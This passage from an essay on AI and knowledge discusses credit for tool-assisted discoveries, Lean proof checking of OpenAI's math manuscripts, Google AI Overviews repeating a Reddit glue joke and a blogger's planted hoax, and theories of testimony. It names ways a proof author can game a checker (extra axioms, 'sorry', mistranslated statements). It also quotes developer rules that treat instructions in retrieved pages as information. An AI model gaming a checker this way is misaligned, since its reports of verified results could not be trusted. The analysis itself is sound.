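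Sissi surely knows that there is a bomb in the suitcase. But her eyes and training are the same as before and the scanner made the difference, so Vaesen thinks the credit belongs to the scanner and its designers. If he is right, the strong reading of the credit condition is false, and counterexamples are very common, since much skilled work now depends on such equipment.

Christoph Kelp replied, in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology* (2013), that such cases pose no new problem and that virtue theorists could already deal with them. They can say, for instance, that the scanner puts Sissi in a condition to use her own ability, much as coffee might. Greco had used a football example in the debate about testimony. A player receives a brilliant pass and only has to tap the ball into an empty net. The pass explains most of the goal, but the player still deserves credit for scoring.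 On this view, credit depends on making the right kind of contribution, which doesn't have to be the largest.

This is a good reply, but it loses much of what made the strong condition attractive. The condition "mainly because of her ability" seemed checkable by comparing causes. "Because of the right kind of contribution" requires a further account of which kinds are right, and our answer will probably depend on what we already think the person knows.

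Extended cognition offers another solution. If the scanner is part of Sissi's mind, her ability includes it, and her success is mainly due to her ability. But this changes who deserves the credit. The ability now belongs to Sissi and the scanner together, yet Sissi still seems to know that there was a bomb when she is at home that evening without the scanner. Anyone who says that the larger system knew must explain how the knowledge became hers. Treating the scanner as outside her mind avoids that problem but requires weakening the credit condition, as Pritchard did. The weaker condition requires less explanation here, because Sissi did recognise the bomb, and that is a significant contribution wherever one draws the boundary of her mind.

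### Measuring what a tool adds

Measuring each contribution might seem simpler. Suppose a strong model answers 40 per cent of a set of questions correctly by itself and 90 per cent with a tool, while a much weaker model with the same tool answers 85 per cent correctly.

Taking the tool away from the strong model lowers the score by 50 points, while replacing the strong model with the weak one lowers it by only 5. A buyer would therefore gain more by spending the money on the tool than on the stronger model. Advertising the 90 per cent as evidence of how much the strong model knows would also be misleading, because more than half of those correct answers depend on the tool.

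The tool's share of the 90 points is harder to state. The tool answers nothing by itself, so removing the model costs all 90. One standard method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each part adds over the orders in which the parts could join. The model adds 40 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, while the tool adds 0 or 50:

$$\phi_{\text{model}}=\frac{40+90}{2}=65,\qquad \phi_{\text{tool}}=\frac{0+50}{2}=25.$$

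The tool contributed 25 points by this method and 50 by simple removal. Both figures are valid, because the two methods compare the full system with different things.

Agreeing on a method would not settle who deserves credit either. Sissi's score would fall to zero with the lights off, but nobody credits the lights for the bombs she finds. Scores are also averages, so a model with a 90 per cent score may have answered a particular question from its weights, with the tool running but making no difference. And a score measures only how often the answers are true, whereas the problem with Temp is why they are true. A test of this kind can show that a system would not succeed without the tool, but it doesn't settle whether what remains counts as an ability, or whose ability it is.

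Anthropic made roughly this comparison with the enzyme. According to Infobae, the company asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same sequences. When the DNA was pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. One model noticed them in only 32 per cent of attempts when it had the DNA in files and a set of analysis tools. In 39 per cent of all its attempts with the files and tools, it never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat. So the tools could make a model worse at this task, presumably because it relied on them instead of reading the DNA directly.

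### Who deserves credit for the enzyme

Finding the right stretch of DNA and recognizing the repeats in it are separate abilities, and only the first was unreliable. Just one search in eleven succeeded, because the agents were bad at finding the DNA. Once a capable model had it in context, the model nearly always recognized the repeats. Someone who happens to look up at the right moment and sees a comet still knows that she saw one. Pritchard distinguishes this harmless luck in getting evidence from the kind that prevents knowledge.

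So even the strong credit condition can favour the model for the modest claim that these viruses carry a row of repeats beside the gene. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, adds in its abstract that the agent recognised the repeats by examining the sequence directly, and attributes this to internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is the sort of evidence one would want to show that an ability belongs to the model and not to its tools. However, it comes from the company that made the claim, and other scientists have not yet reviewed it.

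All of this assumes that a model can have beliefs. Goddu and her colleagues would say that it can't, and that it deserves no more credit than a microscope does for what a biologist sees through it. On their view, the people who read and checked the agent's report are the ones who know. Sissi's case supports this view, because those people can know about the repeats even though the model found them first.

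Others would credit the whole team. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out to CNN that experts had guided the agents. He also wrote that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. By Palermos's criterion, the agents and their tools plausibly form one system, because they interacted constantly for 21 hours. The case for including the scientists in that system is weaker, because on Anthropic's account they gave instructions at the start and received a report at the end. If Mestre is right that people directed the search more closely, that case is stronger. Crediting the whole team also assumes that a group can know things as a group.

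The strong condition can leave nobody with credit for the discovery. This happens if we don't extend anyone's abilities and no single contributor's ability was the main reason for the success. Nobody would then have known about the repeats when the agent filed its report, and perhaps not even after the scientists had checked it. That is hard to believe, since a trained person can see the pattern by reading the sequence, and it is a reason to reject the strong condition when so many contributors are involved.

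Credit for knowing something is also different from credit for discovering it. If Mestre's team identified the repeats in 2022, they knew about them first, even if Claude later found them independently. If Claude instead learned of them from Mestre's drafts, it might know about the repeats, like a student who has read the thesis, but it would be wrong to call the result its discovery. A philosophical theory of credit can't help us decide between these possibilities, but Anthropic's training records could.

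## Proofs and calculations done by other programs

Biologists had to check the agent's report on the enzyme themselves, but in mathematics a computer can do much of the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If a model receives a message that its proof passed such a check, does it know the theorem?

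Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

### How many of the proofs have passed a check

About 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is about 156 of 372 if each family has one main result. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical paper, applies the same percentage to all 722 manuscripts, which would give about 303.

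OpenAI said that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts.

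Mathematicians have examined only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that no computer has checked.

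Errors can spread because some manuscripts build on others. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any procedure can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. The solution depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either result when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote. A reader who checked all 62 pages and found no mistake would therefore still not know whether the solution was correct.

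### What a proof checker does

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that an expert can supply, while a formal proof includes every step and is written in a language with exact rules for what may follow from what. The theorem that the square of an even number is even can be proved either way.

1. Someone writes the statement formally: for every whole number $n$, if there is a whole number $k$ with $n=2k$, then there is a whole number $m$ with $n^2=2m$.
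2. The author of the proof, who may be a person or a model, proposes $m=2k^2$.
3. Helper programs, called tactics, fill in the algebra, using results that are already in a library:

$$n^2=(2k)^2=4k^2=2(2k^2).$$

4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from a rule, a definition or an earlier theorem, and that the proof ends with the statement in step 1.

If the author had proposed $m=k^2$, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because $2k^2$ is not in general equal to $4k^2$.

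The design limits how much anyone has to trust. Even if the model guessed the proof or the tactics contain bugs, a correct kernel will reject a bad step. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect line by line, and they can write a second one independently and compare the results. A fault in the kernel or the hardware could still let a bad proof through. The author can also cheat by adding the theorem as an axiom, or by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof and lets the rest run, so readers have to check for both.

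### Whether the checked statement is the right one

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model left out the word "two" when translating it into Lean. The statement would then be trivial, because every even number greater than 2 is a sum of 2s (10 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2). The kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, and a researcher could then write in the manuscript that a computer had verified Goldbach's conjecture.

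Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Some statements are easier to check than others. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so an expert can compare it with the claim in a few minutes. Checking is much harder when the statement depends on dozens of definitions that the model wrote itself.

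Even a correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to put a deliberately faulty argument into Lean. The theorem was that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The faulty argument factorised it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which can't be right, because at $x=0$ this gives −1 while $p(0)=1$. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation,

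$$p(x)=(x-1)^2(x+1).$$

So the theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the argument the chatbot was supposed to translate is still wrong. A user who saw only that the code ran would probably conclude that Lean had verified the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order $m$ by those of another function up to order $m+4$. The closest Lean results need order $m+5$, so the paper's bound is stronger than what the computer checked. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct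 proofs. If so, people still need to check the written proof, because the Lean code supports the other one.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers mathematical texts of every kind, including ambiguous ones, and a mathematician can still check a particular statement. But it is a reason to doubt that another program could remove the need for such checks altogether.

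### A long multiplication

The same difficulty arises in arithmetic, which language models used to do poorly. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that their new model, GPT-3, got only 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. Many assistants now have a code interpreter, which runs short programs that the model writes and returns the output.

Suppose a user asks for 48,317 × 9,206. The model writes a one-line program, the interpreter returns 444806302, and the model replies "444,806,302", which is correct. Here are four ways it could have gone wrong.

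| Failure | What the model does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program | Writes a plus sign where it needs a multiplication sign | 57,523 |
| Wrong input | Types 48,371 for 48,317 | 445,303,426 |
| Misread output | Swaps two digits when copying the result | 444,860,302 |
| Ignored result | Gives a figure from its weights | Any number, perhaps the right one |

The interpreter works perfectly in all four cases, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how often the user gets the right answer. Some of the errors are also easier to notice than others. A rough estimate, 50,000 × 9,000 = 450 million, exposes the wrong program but neither of the digit swaps. Casting out nines, a traditional check that compares sums of digits, misses the swaps too, because swapping two digits leaves their sum unchanged. To catch them, someone has to compare the program with the question and the reply with the output.

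Mistranslating a theorem into Lean is the same kind of mistake as typing 48,371 by mistake, because in both cases the program correctly answers the wrong question. But comparing a theorem with its formal version is harder than comparing two five-digit numbers.

A case where the model doesn't use the interpreter's result is harder to classify. If the model gives the right product from its weights, the reply is true but the interpreter played no part in it. Researchers could test for this by altering the interpreter's output, just as they could alter the cat's name in Digital Andy's database. But the reply might also stay the same because the model detected the error.

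### Knowledge from computers

Philosophers began to debate this kind of reliance in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to more than a thousand arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, because nobody could do all the checking by hand.

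Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. In his view, a mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means going through it and seeing that it works, but nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians accept that part because they have good evidence that the computer is reliable, much as a physicist trusts an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem is a posteriori, meaning that its justification depends on experience, rather than a priori.

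Tymoczko compared the computer with Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon, but that we have better grounds for trusting computers.

Paul Teller replied that being able to survey a proof matters for checking it but doesn't determine whether it is a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that traditional proofs rely on experience too. Someone who fills ten pages with algebra has to trust that she copied each line correctly and remembers what she proved on page one. The objection is strong because no mathematician holds a 199-page argument in mind at once. If relying on a computer makes knowledge a posteriori, much pen-and-paper mathematics is a posteriori too.

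Tyler Burge accepted the comparison with memory but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he argued that someone can know a theorem a priori by relying on a computer. She has to look at the screen, but on his view looking only gives her access to the result and doesn't help justify her belief. She has an entitlement, a kind of justification that she can have without being able to state it. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what is presented to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. He took intelligible output to be some sign of a rational source, even if the reasoning originally came from the people who built the machine.

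Language models make that last step less secure, because they can produce an intelligible argument whether or not it is sound. OpenAI's warning and the withdrawals gave readers a reason to doubt the unchecked manuscripts, so by Burge's principle readers are no longer entitled to accept them by default. Readers can address the doubt by studying a proof or by looking for evidence that the model is reliable. If they rely on such evidence, their knowledge is at least partly a posteriori, as Tymoczko thought. Burge's account fits an established proof checker better, because readers have less reason to doubt the checker.

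Ernest Sosa's *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006) makes reliability the central issue. Someone who reads a fuel gauge can know how much petrol is left if the gauge is reliable and she reads it competently, even if she has no idea how it works. Calculators seem to give knowledge in the same way, but reliability needs further explanation in mathematics. A good fuel gauge would have shown something else if the tank had been empty, whereas the product of 48,317 and 9,206 could not have been different. A broken calculator that always displays 444,806,302 will therefore never be wrong about that product, yet nobody could learn the product from it. A calculator's reliability has to be judged by how it performs on a range of questions.

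A proof checker reliably checks whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches the English sentence it is meant to express.

### What a model learns from "proof accepted"

Suppose another program has written a Lean proof, and a model receives only the formal statement and the words "proof accepted". Assume for the sake of argument that models can know things. The message supports a series of conclusions, each of which needs something more than the one before:

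1. The checker accepted a proof of the formal statement. The model needs only to have received a genuine message and read it correctly.
2. The formal statement is true. This also requires a sound checker and a proof with no gaps or added axioms.
3. The theorem in the paper is true. This requires the formal statement to mean the same as the theorem.

A model that draws the last conclusion with good grounds for each step knows the theorem in the way that most people know famous theorems, without having followed the proof. This is real knowledge, since there is no reason to demand more of a model than of a physicist who uses a theorem she has never proved. But if the model has assumed that the translation is faithful, it may know only that some formal statement has a proof. If it mistranslated Goldbach's conjecture, it doesn't know that the conjecture is true, however reliable the checker is.

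None of this amounts to understanding why the theorem is true. Someone who understands why $p(x)$ is never negative for $x\ge -1$ can point out that $(x-1)^2$ is a square and that $x+1$ is not negative in that range. She can also tell that the claim fails below −1, where $x+1$ is negative. The words "proof accepted" don't include any of these reasons. Changing the problem is therefore a good test of understanding. Maps on the surface of a ring-shaped doughnut can need seven colours, and a mathematician who understood the four-colour proof could say which part of it fails there. A model that knew only that the checker had accepted the proof would have to work this out itself or find it somewhere else.

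If the model wrote the proof itself, that is some evidence that it understands the result. The chatbot that Bastounis and colleagues tested found the correct factorisation, which is most of what there is to understand about that polynomial. A 199-page proof is weaker evidence, since a model could find the steps by trying many and keeping those that the checker accepts. Mathematicians can find out whether the model can explain the main idea, or adapt it to a related problem, by asking it.

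The result also depends on what counts as the knower. The message "Proof accepted" enters the context but doesn't change the weights, so the bare model learns nothing from it. If the deployed system includes the checker, then the system itself has gone through every step of the proof. But the kernel that checked the steps doesn't understand what the theorem is about, and the model, which might understand it, did not process the steps.

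### Instruments and speakers

A proof checker has no intention to inform or deceive anyone. Its makers can test it on thousands of faulty proofs and count how many it accepts, and the result won't depend on whom the proofs would benefit. A speaker's record is a different kind of evidence. Simon might tell the truth for twenty years to gain the Martians' trust and then lie about the theorem that matters most to him. Tymoczko's comparison leaves out this difference. A checker's mistakes come from bugs and faults, which people can look for without considering motives.

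People can still use an instrument to deceive. If someone knowingly had a computer check the trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture and then announced a proof of the real one, the announcement would be a lie, even though the computer's result was accurate.

A language model has some features of both. Researchers can measure how often it multiplies correctly, with or without an interpreter, as they would test a calculator. But the model also writes the sentence reporting the result to the user, and that sentence looks like an assertion. Whether a model can intend to deceive is disputed. Measuring the accuracy of its final replies is therefore safer than inferring it from the accuracy of the tool.

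Unlike an instrument, a speaker can take responsibility for a claim. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents an earlier set of results from August, says that the company's staff helped to formalise the proofs and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data, which is a much weaker assurance. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. According to Hindustan Times, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is public, outsiders cannot run it through a checker, and those who believe the result must take OpenAI's word for it.

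## A search summary that took a joke as advice

Anyone who believes OpenAI about a proof it has not published is relying on testimony, which means learning something from what someone else says or writes. Assistants that search the web also rely on testimony, because people wrote most of what they find. A well-known series of mistakes by Google's search engine shows how this can go wrong.

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are short answers, shown above the links, that a language model writes using search results. When people asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, the overview suggested adding "⅛ cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the idea to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. The commenter wrote that glue would "add a little unique flavor"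 and named a favourite brand, but said "any glue will work as long as it's non-toxic". The overview repeated the suggestion without indicating that it was a joke.

Another overview stated that geologists recommend eating one rock a day, according to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*. Google explained both errors in its blog post *AI Overviews*. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, so there was little serious writing on the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to that page. Google blamed the glue error on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. It then limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question.

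In June, a search for how much glue to put on pizza could still produce the advice to use glue, according to Roytburg (2024) in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*. The answer now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. That article is good evidence that Google gave the advice, but it doesn't support the advice itself.

### How accurate the summaries are now

Later tests found far fewer absurd answers, but also that the pages an overview cites often don't fully support its claims. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, reports a test by the AI company Oumi on 4,326 factual questions. The overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. But the share of correct answers whose cited pages did not fully support them rose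 from 37 to 56 per cent. Oumi calculates that 39 per cent of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Google objected that the questions contained errors and were unlike real searches. The Decoder adds that the test didn't compare the overviews with what people would have learned from ordinary search results. Oumi made the model that checked for support, and reports checking it by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate overviews.

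Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used popular searches instead. They divided 7,491 overviews from March and April into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims and contradicted 2.66 per cent. The true share of unsupported claims could be as low as about 5.3 per cent, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts. Such posts, including Reddit comments, made up 14.2 per cent of the overviews' citations but 49.9 per cent of the links on the first page of results.

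Results for health questions were worse in September 2026. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 such questions to Google and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the statements that had citations. Physicians had listed in advance wrong or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions with overviews, and 22.2 per cent of those overviews made at least one of these claims. In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, 94.8 per cent of health claims matched their sources. The two studies used different software to check the claims, and the questions in the later study were much longer, averaging 44 words. An earlier audit by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found medical safeguards in only 11 per cent of overviews on baby care and pregnancy.

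An answer can be bad even when its source supports it, as with the advice about glue. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate the physicians judged it to be. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that the model may have answered mainly from its weights, or found citations after writing the answer, but they had no way to tell. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, advice that appeared on none of the cited pages.

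### Why a retrieved page is testimony

The glue case is a good reason to treat retrieved documents as testimony and not as the system's own memory. The system did not write the page and had never accepted what it states. A document's author may be joking, mistaken or lying, or writing for readers who already know the context. The reader of a forum comment, unlike the reader of a proof checker's output, therefore has to work out what the author was trying to do.

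The Reddit comment was a joke, so strictly speaking it wasn't testimony that glue improves pizza. The idea was first presented as advice in the overview. Checking the commenter's honesty or expertise would not have caught this mistake. The satire about rocks was harder to recognise because it had moved from a humour site to the website of a company with expertise in geology.

Some retrieved text is more like an instrument reading. Xu and colleagues think that overviews about the weather took their temperatures and wind speeds from data feeds rather than from the text of the pages they cited. It makes little sense to ask whether such readings are sincere. But someone wrote nearly everything else these systems retrieve, and even a page of figures may contain what its author wanted people to believe.

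### Two accounts of when to believe what one is told

Philosophers mostly agree that testimony can give knowledge. In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs to be justified in believing a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two main answers.

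According to a view that goes back to Hume, a hearer needs positive reasons to think that testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not rest on testimony. Suppose a friend says he has a new puppy. The hearer may believe him because she has seen for herself over the years that he tells the truth about such things. Critics reply that a three-year-old can learn from her parents without having such a record to go on.

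According to the other account, which goes back to Thomas Reid, hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Burge applies a modern version of it to computer proofs. Lackey's visitor to Chicago, who asks a stranger the way to a tower, can simply accept the answer. The usual objection is that this licenses gullibility, since it seems to allow someone to believe a random blogger. Some defenders therefore add that the hearer must stay alert for reasons to doubt.

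If a language model can be a hearer, Hume's condition is very hard for it to meet, because its weights come largely from text that people wrote. If it has learned that medical journals are more reliable than forums, it probably learned this from testimony. The model is in a worse position than the child, who can look in the cupboard to check whether her mother was right about the biscuits. A model with a code interpreter can check some claims for itself, but not claims about how a pizza tastes.

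Neither account justifies the advice about glue. Nothing suggested that the commenter was a reliable cook, so Hume's condition was not met. Default trust did not justify the advice because there were obvious reasons for doubt, including the fact that glue isn't food, which the model's weights almost certainly contained.

A hoax from 2026 shows the difference between these views more clearly. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first because of a South Dakota championship that he had made up. A day later, Google's answer listed him first and cited his victory. This is close to the philosophers' example of the random blogger. A hearer who trusts by default has no special reason to doubt that the contest took place, although an alert one might wonder about a man who ranks himself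 first. A follower of Hume would want some evidence that the blog was reliable before believing it. Google's spokesman replied that most examples of such manipulation involve searches that people wouldn't really make.

Default trust is most plausible where speakers usually tell the truth and hearers have some sense of when they don't. It suits the web poorly, because anyone can write a page to get an AI system to repeat it, as Germain did. A hybrid view fits better. It requires the hearer to have only enough reason to make trust sensible, but it also requires the speaker to be reliable. A search system could meet the hearer's requirement by judging what kind of page it has found. Whether it then learned anything would still depend partly on whether the author was reliable, however careful the system was.

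### A hearer or a channel?

Both accounts apply only to hearers. If the model merely carries words from an author to a user, as a telephone line does, it needs no reasons to trust the author. The user is then the hearer, and has to decide whether to believe the testimony.

A Munich court considered a legal version of this question in 2026. Google's overviews had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to DW, the overviews had confused the publishers with companies that really were dishonest, and invented connections between them. Google relied on a rule that protects a search engine when it acts as a "passive conduit" for other people's content, as an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2026) explains. The court rejected this defence and issued a temporary injunction. It held that the overviews were Google's own content, The Decoder (2026) reports.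 According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the court reasoned that an overview arranges its sources into a new account and makes assertions that appear on none of the cited pages.

The ruling decides who is liable. It doesn't imply that any part of the system believed what the overviews stated, since a company can be responsible for a text that nobody there has read. But the court's observation counts against the idea of a pure channel, because a channel doesn't add claims of its own. A channel also doesn't remove the author. If Google had shown the Reddit comment itself, with the username and the replies, most people would have seen the joke.

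A system could count as a hearer in a modest sense if it can decline to accept a claim when there is reason to doubt it. Experiments can test for this behavior, and the results may vary between systems. In the glue case, the system passed the claim on uncritically but presented it as advice from Google.

Goddu and her colleagues, who compare language models to maps, would say that the user is the only hearer. The user then needs to know who the original speaker was, and citations often don't show this. Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, although the Times found a newspaper report from 1986. Google cited a set of holiday-style photographs on Facebook with no opening date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A user who followed all three links would still not know which source the answer came from.

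### The endorsement dilemma

If retrieved pages count as part of the system's memory, Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement creates a dilemma. If the system accepts whatever it retrieves, it meets the condition but will sooner or later repeat a joke as advice, as with the glue recommendation. If it checks each page before accepting it, it treats the page as outside evidence rather than as memory. Clark saw the same tension in any tool that people use with care.

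The best reply is that people check their memories too. A woman remembers leaving her keys on the kitchen table, finds the table empty, and decides she must be thinking of yesterday. Nobody would conclude that her memory had been outside her mind. People accept most of what they remember without question and correct it when something doesn't fit. If that is enough for memory, automatic endorsement is too strict a condition, and documents that a system occasionally checks could still be part of its mind.

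This reply answers the dilemma, but it doesn't show that web pages are memories. Reid and Burge think people also accept testimony by default and correct it when something doesn't fit. So neither checking nor default trust distinguishes memory from testimony, and some other difference must separate them.

The most plausible difference is in the questions that doubt raises. When the woman doubts her memory of the keys, she asks whether she saw them there and whether she has confused two days, but to check a web page she has to ask who wrote it, how they knew and what they wanted. Inga's memory of the museum's address probably began as testimony too, but she had the chance to judge the source when she heard it, and has relied on the address as her own knowledge since then.

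This fits the weaker condition about the past, that the knower must already have taken in the information. Under that condition, an agent's notes can be memories even if the agent checks them. A forum comment that is new to the system is testimony, however readily the model accepts it. A database that experts have selected, such as the one behind Digital Andy, falls in between. The system has more reason to trust it because its builders have already judged the sources, but the system did not judge them itself.

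### When a page contradicts the weights

We can test how far a model behaves like a hearer who can refuse to believe something by giving it a document that contradicts what it learned in training, though this is only one way to do so. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, added text often kept models from using what they already had in their weights, which suggests that models can be very deferential.

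Google's overviews sometimes make the opposite mistake, stating that there is no evidence for something true. The Times reports that a man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and was told that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Another overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's website, which lists him. These are single cases, and outsiders can't tell which text the model received. In the second case, the software may have passed on only part of the page.

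*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, measured the balance more carefully. The researchers asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, first without any document, to see what the models' weights supplied. They then asked again with a document in which they had changed the correct answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models gave up a correct answer for the document's wrong one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own first answer. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current ones.

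Both tendencies are reasonable in a hearer. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives

$$\text{odds after reading}=\frac{P(\text{page states it}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{page states it}\mid\text{false})}\times\text{odds before reading}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page is 100 times more likely to state a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. If a model starts with even odds on the claim, the page should raise them to 100 to 1, and the model should accept the claim. If it starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that glue improves pizza, the same page should raise them only to 1 to 100, and the model should still reject the claim. The ratio would be far lower than 100 for a comment on a forum where people often joke. Further pages that repeat the comment should add almost nothing, because they aren't independent evidence.

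The rule requires estimating how reliable the page is, and models have been weak at this. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions. The models relied mostly on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people take as signs of reliability, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. The Reddit comment was highly relevant to the question about cheese, which is presumably why the search found it. If relevance also determines what a model believes, the model adds no check beyond the search.

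### What developers tell models to trust

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models should treat such material. Under Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave, Claude should treat instructions in search results, documents and tool outputs as information, not as orders. It may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This amounts to default trust for good tools and something closer to Hume's caution for doubtful pages.

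The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a similar rule about instructions. Tool outputs, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default, so the model should not obey an instruction on a web page to forward the user's emails.

However, the rule about authority does not stop a model from believing a page. The glue comment contained no orders, so a model could follow the rule perfectly, treat the comment purely as information, and still pass the recipe on as good advice. Anthropic's remark about low-quality websites addresses this problem more directly, but it only helps if the model can recognise such a site. That would have been easy with a joke on Reddit but harder with the article about eating rocks, which was on the website of a geological software company.

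## News assistants and the rule of asserting only what one knows

A search assistant that judges a web page credible must still decide how to word what it found there. It can state a claim as fact, attribute the claim to the page, or tell the user that it doesn't have a good answer. Philosophers have long debated whether one should assert only what one knows, a rule that would settle many of these choices. News is a good place to apply the rule because the facts change quickly and journalists have checked thousands of answers from assistants.

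### What journalists found in the answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the assistants the same 30 questions. The questions reflected what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Before each question, the broadcaster asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

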